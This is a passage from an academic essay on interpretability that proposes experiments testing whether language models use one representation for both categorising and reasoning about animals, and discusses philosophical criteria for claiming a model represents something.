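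To compare categorisation with induction, a researcher could begin each prompt with two invented facts and a new breed: "Terriers and greyhounds have velin. Ragdolls and Maine Coons have dorin. Consider the corgi." The prompt would end with either "Is it a dog or a cat?" or "Does it have velin or dorin?" The model processes text from left to right, so the activations for "corgi" are the same whichever question follows, and swapping them is the same intervention in both tasks. Neither question has a yes-or-no answer, so a general tendency to agree can't produce the result. The model also can't answer by copying, because the facts don't mention corgis.

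She would keep only breeds for which the model answers both questions correctly. She would use only the membership question to look for a subspace of the activations for "corgi" where copying in the values from a prompt about Siamese changes the answer from "dog" to "cat". She would then make the same swap on new breeds and ask about the hormone. If the model uses that subspace for induction, its answer should change from velin to dorin.

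The swap might instead carry over the name of the Siamese's hormone, if the model has already computed it by the time it processes "Siamese". Reversing the hormones in the Siamese prompt, so that ragdolls have velin and terriers have dorin, can rule this out. Copying the name would then leave the answer as velin, while copying the information that the animal is a cat would change it to dorin.

She would then reverse the order, training a second subspace on the hormone question and testing it on membership. Both subspaces should come from the same layer, have the same number of dimensions and be trained on the same number of prompts. It would be best to repeat the procedure at several layers, because Laubrock's results changed so much between layers 8 and 16.

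Because the tasks may differ in difficulty, she could compare each result with the effect of replacing all the activations for "corgi" with those for "Siamese". Suppose this changes 90% of the labels and 60% of the hormone answers. A subspace that changes 81% of the labels and 54% of the hormone answers would then have 90% of the full effect on both. Random subspaces of the same size would show how much change to expect by chance. A second wording of each question would show how well a subspace transfers within one use, which is the most transfer she could reasonably expect between the two uses.

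A more serious problem is that changing a large enough subspace could turn the corgi into a Siamese in every respect. Both answers would then change even if the model had separate representations for them. One check is to ask the model where the breed comes from. If the model only treats the corgi as a cat, it should still answer Wales. A stricter check is to search for a subspace that changes the label but not the answer about the hormone, then for one that does the reverse. Each search should penalise changes to the other answer and be evaluated only on breeds and hormones that were not used in training.

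The three possible answers predict different results:

| If the model has | Subspace trained on membership | Subspace trained on hormones | Search for subspaces that change only one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared representation | Changes both answers | Changes both answers | Fails for both |
| Separate representations | Changes only the label | Changes only the hormone | Succeeds for both |
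| Several representations, each serving both uses | Changes some inferences and not others | Changes some labels and not others | Depends on the kind of information, not on the task |

Breed names can't properly test the last possibility, because the name "corgi" could activate every representation of dogs at once. A better test would describe invented animals, some that look and bark like dogs and others that were born to dogs but look like cats. It would also include inferences that depend on different properties. Whether an animal has a certain hormone probably depends on its ancestry, while whether a certain flea can live on it probably depends on its coat. If the model has something like a prototype and a theory, a subspace trained to recognise dogs by their looks should affect inferences about fleas more than inferences about hormones, and a subspace trained to recognise them by their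 parents should do the opposite. Two different representations would then link categorisation to induction.

The membership subspace could also change the hormone answers while the hormone subspace leaves the labels unchanged. The model may first work out that a corgi is a dog and then use this to form a separate representation for inferring its properties. If so, a subspace trained on hormones at an earlier layer, before the second representation forms, should change the labels too. If no hormone subspace changes the labels at any layer, the membership subspace probably contains extra information that only the inference uses. The stricter search should be able to remove that information without affecting the labels.

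## What a claim of representation should state

One subspace of a model's activations might control both whether the model labels a corgi a dog and which hormone it predicts corgis have. Researchers would probably say that this subspace represents dogs, but many would say the same of a subspace that controlled only the label, or of one from which a probe could merely read that the text was about a dog. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, points out that people in machine learning often call any internal state a representation. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word for a state that is about something and helps to explain what a system does. Problems arise when someone has evidence for a representation in the first sense but draws conclusions that require the second.

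### What makes a state about dogs

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain why the philosopher Jerry Fodor rejected the simplest account of representation, on which an internal state represents whatever it carries information about. A state that occurs when a dog is present also correlates with the light that the dog reflects and with the image on the retina. What Fodor called the disjunction problem arises because a horse in poor light may sometimes cause the same state. The state then correlates better with "a dog or a badly lit horse" than with "a dog", and if that is its content, it was never wrong about the horse.

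Teleosemantic accounts, such as Ruth Millikan's, add a function. A state represents dogs if its function is to indicate dogs, and it has that function because indicating dogs helped earlier animals of the same kind to act successfully. If a horse triggers the state, that is an error. Donald Davidson's swamp thought experiment is a well-known difficulty for this view. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact duplicate of a living person. The duplicate behaves just like the person but has no history, so on the classical version of the account none of its states are about anything. According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that the duplicate's states would have no settled content at first, but thinks they would gain it as the duplicate learned from success and failure.

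Shea's answer matters for neural networks, which are trained but did not evolve. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, cite the argument that training is a form of selection and can therefore give internal states functions. But training may give a state a different function from the one a researcher has in mind. If a classifier's training pictures included no toy dogs, statues or wolves, responding to dog-shaped things earned the same reward as responding to dogs. Training then doesn't settle whether the state represents dogs or dog-shaped things.

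Structural accounts start instead from correspondence, as when a map represents a region because its dots are arranged like the towns. Beckmann and Queloz looked for such a correspondence in Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They plotted in two dimensions the directions along which linear probes read the state of each of the 64 squares. Neighbouring squares had neighbouring directions, and the plot reproduced the grid of the board. They add that earlier researchers found a weaker trace of the board even with probes trained on random projections of the moves, so part of the pattern may come from the method. They didn't test whether the network uses this arrangement. It is also unclear whether Llama uses the grid of words found in its activations, since the grid survived an intervention that made the model much worse at predicting the next word.

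Shea combines these ideas. On his account, a representation has a relation to the world that the system can exploit, such as correlation or correspondence, and takes part in internal processes that help the system perform a task. A researcher who finds a correlation or correspondence therefore still needs to show that the representation takes part in such processes.

### Harding's three criteria

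Harding makes conditions of this kind testable on a language model. In one of her examples, a version of BERT classifies sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. It wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher explains the error by saying that the model represented "waltzes" as a verb. To evaluate this explanation, we need to know what it means for BERT to represent a word's part of speech, and to misrepresent it.

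Harding divides the network at one layer. The lower part turns an input s into activations h(s), and the upper part turns h(s) into an output. A task D is a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is, and h(D) is the set of activations that those inputs produce. The activations h(D) represent a property Z if they meet three criteria:

- Information: h(D) carries information about Z.
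- Use: the system uses this information to perform the task D.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for h(s) to misrepresent Z for an input s in D.

A probe that reads parts of speech from BERT's activations would be evidence that the activations contain that information. If BERT also uses the information, removing it should make BERT's judgements of grammar worse. A misrepresentation occurs when the upper layers, treating the activations in the usual way, process an input as if it had a property that it lacks. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes how to test for this by copying activations from an input that has the property into the processing of one that doesn't, and checking whether the model becomes more likely to make the corresponding mistake. If the explanation about "waltzes" is right, the reverse should also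 work, so replacing the activations at that word with those of a noun should make BERT accept the sentence.

Othello-GPT comes close to meeting all three criteria. Probes can recover the board from its activations almost perfectly. When researchers changed the activations for a disc from one colour to the other, the network output moves that were legal only on the altered board. This shows that the network was using the information and that researchers could make it misrepresent the board. However, Beckmann and Queloz report that the network seems to rely less on this representation in the last few moves of a game, perhaps because simpler rules then work well enough. Tests on the opening would therefore not support a claim about the whole game.

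By contrast, the layout direction that Lovering and Pavlick deleted met the information criterion but apparently not the use criterion. After the deletion, the networks could still tell apart figures that differed only in layout.

The criteria also apply to relations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies them to a system that compares pairs of faces. If the part that registers whether two faces have the same expression responds "same" to faces whose expressions differ, its error can help explain a wrong answer. The same reasoning applies to the relation in "corgis are a kind of dog", which Rodriguez and colleagues looked for in the "daxable" experiments.

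Because the use criterion applies to a particular task, a state can represent dogs in one task and not in another. Suppose a network has two internal numbers, a and b, which are both 1 for every dog in its data and 0 for everything else. It uses only a to name an animal and only b to predict the animal's hormone. A probe could read "dog" from either number in either task, but changing a would alter only the name, and changing b only the prediction. Under Harding's criteria, a therefore represents dogs only when the network names animals, and b only when it predicts hormones.

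*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying the criteria to a task makes claims of representation much less general, and so less useful for explaining what a model does. The objection is fair, since a psychologist who says that someone has a concept of dogs hopes to explain many things that person does. But the definition shouldn't assume that generality, because whether one representation serves both categorisation and induction is the question in dispute. Researchers can still reach a general claim by testing the same state in several tasks.

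The same paper would leave out the misrepresentation criterion, because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. The criterion is still useful for working out what a state represents, whether or not it belongs in a definition. Suppose a state that usually responds to dogs also responds to a toy dog. This is a mistake if the state represents dogs, but not if it represents dog-shaped things. If the network then predicts that the toy has a hormone found in dogs, it is treating the toy as a dog. If it labels the toy "dog" but doesn't predict the hormone, the state seems better described as representing dog-shaped things. Tests of induction can therefore help establish what a state represents, even for someone mainly interested in categorisation.

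Harding calls the criteria building blocks for a theory of representation and doesn't present them as strictly necessary and sufficient. She thinks researchers could still treat them as a rough definition in many experiments.

### Information that is present, usable or used

Not everyone wants a strict definition. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, who come from philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, deliberately don't look for one, and think there may be no single concept of representation that even they would all accept. They describe three levels at which researchers speak of representations:

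| Level | What counts as a representation of dogs | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Any state that depends statistically on whether a dog is present | The state correlates with dogs |
| Usable | A state whose information is relevant to the system's goals, or is in a format that later stages could read | A linear probe can detect dogs |
| Used | A state whose information actually affects later processing | Changing the state changes what the system does |

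The first level is so permissive that a person's heart rate counts as representing how excited she is. This level also cannot account for misrepresentation. Someone who puts on glasses that swap left and right will reach for things on the wrong side, and it is natural to say that her visual system misrepresents where they are. But her visual system still carries as much information about their positions as before, because a consistent swap loses no information.

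How useful information is depends on its format and on the task. The retina's signals contain enough information to identify an object, but a linear probe can't extract it until the brain has processed the signals further. The texture of a maze's walls doesn't help a rat find food, but it may help the rat find a place to climb out. Similarly, information about an animal's ancestry might help little in naming it but be essential for predicting its hormones.

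Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels, and each suits some research. An engineer who wants to know how efficiently a network compresses pictures doesn't need to know what the later layers do with them. Accepting all the levels seems right as long as researchers say which one they mean. Baker and colleagues mention that neuroscientists often show only that a neuron's activity correlates with something, while implying that other parts of the brain use that activity. Walsh and Barkett avoided this mistake when they studied the realisation effect. Their direction distinguished realised losses from paper losses quite well, but they tested its effect on the model's wagers before making any claim about control.

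A claim that a network uses information about dogs is incomplete unless it states what the network uses that information for. In the tiny network, a and b both reach the third level.

### Agreement between models

Some researchers look for evidence of representation in the agreement between different models. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and others proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that models represent things in increasingly similar ways as they get larger and better, because they all approximate the same underlying reality.

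To gather the evidence, a researcher computes how similar each model's activations are for every pair of inputs, then checks whether the two models' tables of similarities match. If corgis and terriers are close together in both models, and teapots are far from both breeds, the tables match for these three inputs. Huh and others found that the match improves as models get larger and do better on benchmarks, even between text models and image models.

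Landau and Keren argue that such agreement does not show what either model represents, because the disjunction problem applies to two models as much as to one. Corgis and terriers would be close together, and teapots far away, if both models represented dogs, if both represented furry things, or if one represented dogs and the other living things. Adding a toy dog to the comparison might distinguish some of these possibilities, but others would remain. Landau and Keren want researchers to identify the states that carry the content and to show how those states contribute to success and failure in particular tasks.

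They also cite a 2026 paper by Fabian Gröger and others, which found that larger models are more likely to agree by chance. Once Gröger and others corrected for this, many of the reported effects disappeared, though some local agreement remained. The remaining agreement suggests that different models learn similar structures from their data. But a table of similarities doesn't show how a model uses them. Two models could represent corgis and terriers as equally similar, while only one uses that similarity to extend a new property from one breed to the other.

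### "Feature" and "concept"

The nouns in a claim of representation can be as ambiguous as the verb. Researchers use "feature" both for a property of the input and for a part of the network, sometimes in neighbouring sentences. Beckmann and Queloz, for example, describe a feature as a dimension along which the model separates inputs, and then say that the model attends to features of the input.

Readers can usually tell which sense is meant, but a sentence may be true in one sense and false in the other. When Anthropic's researchers steered Claude into calling itself the Golden Gate Bridge, the bridge feature was extremely active in the network, although there was no bridge in the conversation. When a larger dictionary replaces a "dog" feature with one for each breed, the direction splits, but the property of being a dog doesn't change. Williams and colleagues add that the two senses belong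 to different research questions. One is what a model represents, such as facts about the world or only patterns in text, and the other is which parts of the network represent it.

In their survey, Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour associated with it. A feature in this sense is clearly a part of the network. The causal condition is demanding, because a direction found by a probe doesn't qualify until someone has intervened on it. Most of the roughly 12 million active entries in Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary don't qualify either, because nobody has tested them individually. But the definition doesn't specify which behaviour must change. A direction that affects only the word "dog" and another that affects only predictions about hormones could both be called "the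 dog feature".

The survey defines a concept as a reusable unit of information that people can identify across contexts. This definition doesn't assume that the same state in the network carries a concept for both categorisation and induction. In Barez and colleagues' example, the word "bank", the contexts are passages of text. A reader needs the rest of the sentence to tell whether the word means a financial institution, but the concept of a financial institution should be the same from one sentence to the next. The example doesn't compare different uses of the concept, such as recognising a bank and predicting what it will charge. The definition also identifies a concept by its meaning rather than its location in the network, so a model could have one concept of dogs carried by two separate states, one for each use.

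The definition does assume something about content, however. Calling the information about dogs a unit implies that a model draws on the same information whenever dogs come up. If a model recognised dogs by their looks but predicted their hormones from their ancestry, it would have two units of information, and it would be unclear which was the concept of "a dog", one of the survey's own examples. Machery finds the same difficulty in people, who may have both a prototype and a theory of dogs. The definition works well for information that recurs across texts, but a researcher who means that a concept recurs across tasks should say so and test it.

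### Many mechanisms behind one answer

Beckmann and Queloz use stronger language than most. They hold that understanding consists in grasping connections, and they argue that features can give a model conceptual understanding. They consider the bridge feature a functional analogue of a concept because it connects many descriptions and pictures of the bridge and affects what the model writes.

They place factual connections, such as the one between Michael Jordan and basketball, at a second level of understanding, and general principles at a third. So a model can count as having conceptual understanding of the bridge, in their sense, even if there is no evidence that it would apply a new fact about it. The definition is acceptable, but most readers take "understanding" to mean more, so a report of the result should say which level the evidence supports.

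The same paper gives good reasons not to speak of "the" mechanism behind an answer. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of parallel mechanisms. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combines an estimate of about 92 with separate calculations that the answer ends in 95 and in 5. When it completes a sentence about the sport that Michael Jordan plays, one pathway responds to words like "plays" and "sport" and makes every sport more likely, while another responds to his name and makes basketball more likely.

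Inferences about categories can also depend on a mixture of logical form and subject matter. Researchers have found a part of a model that follows the logical form of a syllogism, but other parts that respond to the subject matter can outweigh it. The model is less likely to accept a valid argument that starts from "all apples are vegetations" than one that starts from "all apples are edible fruits". This resembles the behaviour of Sloman's participants, who knew that penguins were birds but were less confident in extending a property of all birds to them.

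Recalling facts and reasoning from given ones may also depend on different weights. Beckmann and Queloz cite an experiment that removed the weights that matter for only a few inputs. The model became much worse at reciting text and answering questions from memory, but it could still mostly reason logically and answer questions about a given passage. If this holds for categories, the memory that labradors bark and the inference that they are daxable might use different parts of the model. An intervention that changed one but not the other would then be evidence about memory, and only indirectly about categorisation and induction.

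If several mechanisms contribute to most answers, a researcher has to specify which behaviour she wants to explain. Williams and colleagues argue that it is misleading to treat studying behaviour and studying mechanisms as rivals. Behaviour shows what needs explaining, and errors in unusual cases can suggest how a model works. They also doubt that a network has one true division into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals for different purposes. Similarly, one dictionary of features may be better for controlling a model and another for explaining how it generalises.

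The dispute among psychologists over the word "concept" suggests three options for interpretability researchers. They could drop the word and describe what they found, for instance "a direction that separates texts about dogs from other texts". They could distinguish kinds of concept, such as a network's prototype of dogs and its theory of dogs. Or they could use "concept" for everything the network uses to process information about dogs, in which case a single direction would be only part of the concept.

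For a single direction, it seems best to drop the word "concept", because the other policies all need further evidence. To speak of a prototype, a researcher would have to show that the state works like one, and to speak of a whole with parts, she would have to show that the parts affect one another. The longer description that replaces "concept" is also more informative. The word remains useful for asking whether a network has anything like a person's concept of dogs, though finding a single direction is unlikely to answer that question.

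### Six things to name

None of these authors gives a full recipe for wording a claim of representation. The list below is a proposal that combines Harding's criteria with the gaps in the experiments on stripes, the Golden Gate Bridge and "daxable". A claim should name:

- the vehicle, meaning which internal state, in which layer and at which tokens, and how the researchers found it
- the content, along with any close alternatives that the evidence doesn't exclude
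- the task on which they measured its effect
- the intervention and how large it was, or the fact that there was none
- the inputs that the evidence covers
- the important uses that nobody has tested

How researchers find the vehicle can affect the result. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes methods that start from inputs related to a concept, methods that score the model's outputs, and methods that find features first and interpret them afterwards. A direction found from pictures of dogs is likely to detect dogs well, while one found by scoring predictions about dogs may be better for controlling those predictions. If the two directions differ, the cause could be the methods rather than separate representations in the model.

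Close alternatives matter because an intervention can remove more than the concept it targets. Iterative null space projection repeatedly trains a probe and deletes the direction it finds. According to Williams and colleagues, Harding argues that this method fails to distinguish the content a researcher has in mind from other content confounded with it. If most of the dogs in a set of photographs are on grass, deleting "dog" may also delete much of "grass".

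A title or abstract has no room for all six items, but it can name the task. "Represents dogs when labelling photographs" is only three words longer than "represents dogs", and it lets the reader infer that nobody has tested the state on induction.

A claim about how an image classifier recognises zebras could state that, in GoogLeNet, a small step along a direction separating photographs of striped things from random photographs would raise the score for "zebra" on most photographs of zebras. This is better than the usual claim that the classifier represents stripes and uses them to recognise zebras, because the direction may also reflect other things that the striped photographs had in common. The predicted rise comes from a gradient, which estimates the effect of a tiny change without anyone making it. Barez and colleagues accordingly list concept activation vectors among the methods that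 generally provide no causal evidence. GoogLeNet outputs only labels, so its predictions about an animal's hidden properties are untested.

The claim that Claude 3 Sonnet has a concept of the Golden Gate Bridge could become a claim about one direction, which a sparse autoencoder found in activations from the middle of the model. The direction is most active on text about the bridge, in several languages, and also responds to pictures of the bridge. Holding the direction at ten times its highest normal activity made the model describe itself as the bridge. The direction might represent the bridge as a topic or as a particular object. The experiments don't show how much the model depends on the direction at ordinary levels of activity, or whether the model needs it to apply a new fact about the bridge.

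The claim about "daxable" needs the most care because the experiment is easy to overstate. In four language models, Rodriguez and colleagues found a subspace of the activations at the end of the second noun that affects whether the model extends an invented property from one category of everyday things to another. Copying the subspace's values between prompts usually produced the answer that category membership predicts. The subspace may hold the relation between the two categories, the two nouns themselves or the answer the model is about to give. Nobody has tested whether the same swap changes the model's answer when it is asked whether a corgi is a dog. The experiment therefore does not establish that models represent corgis as dogs and use this to infer their properties.
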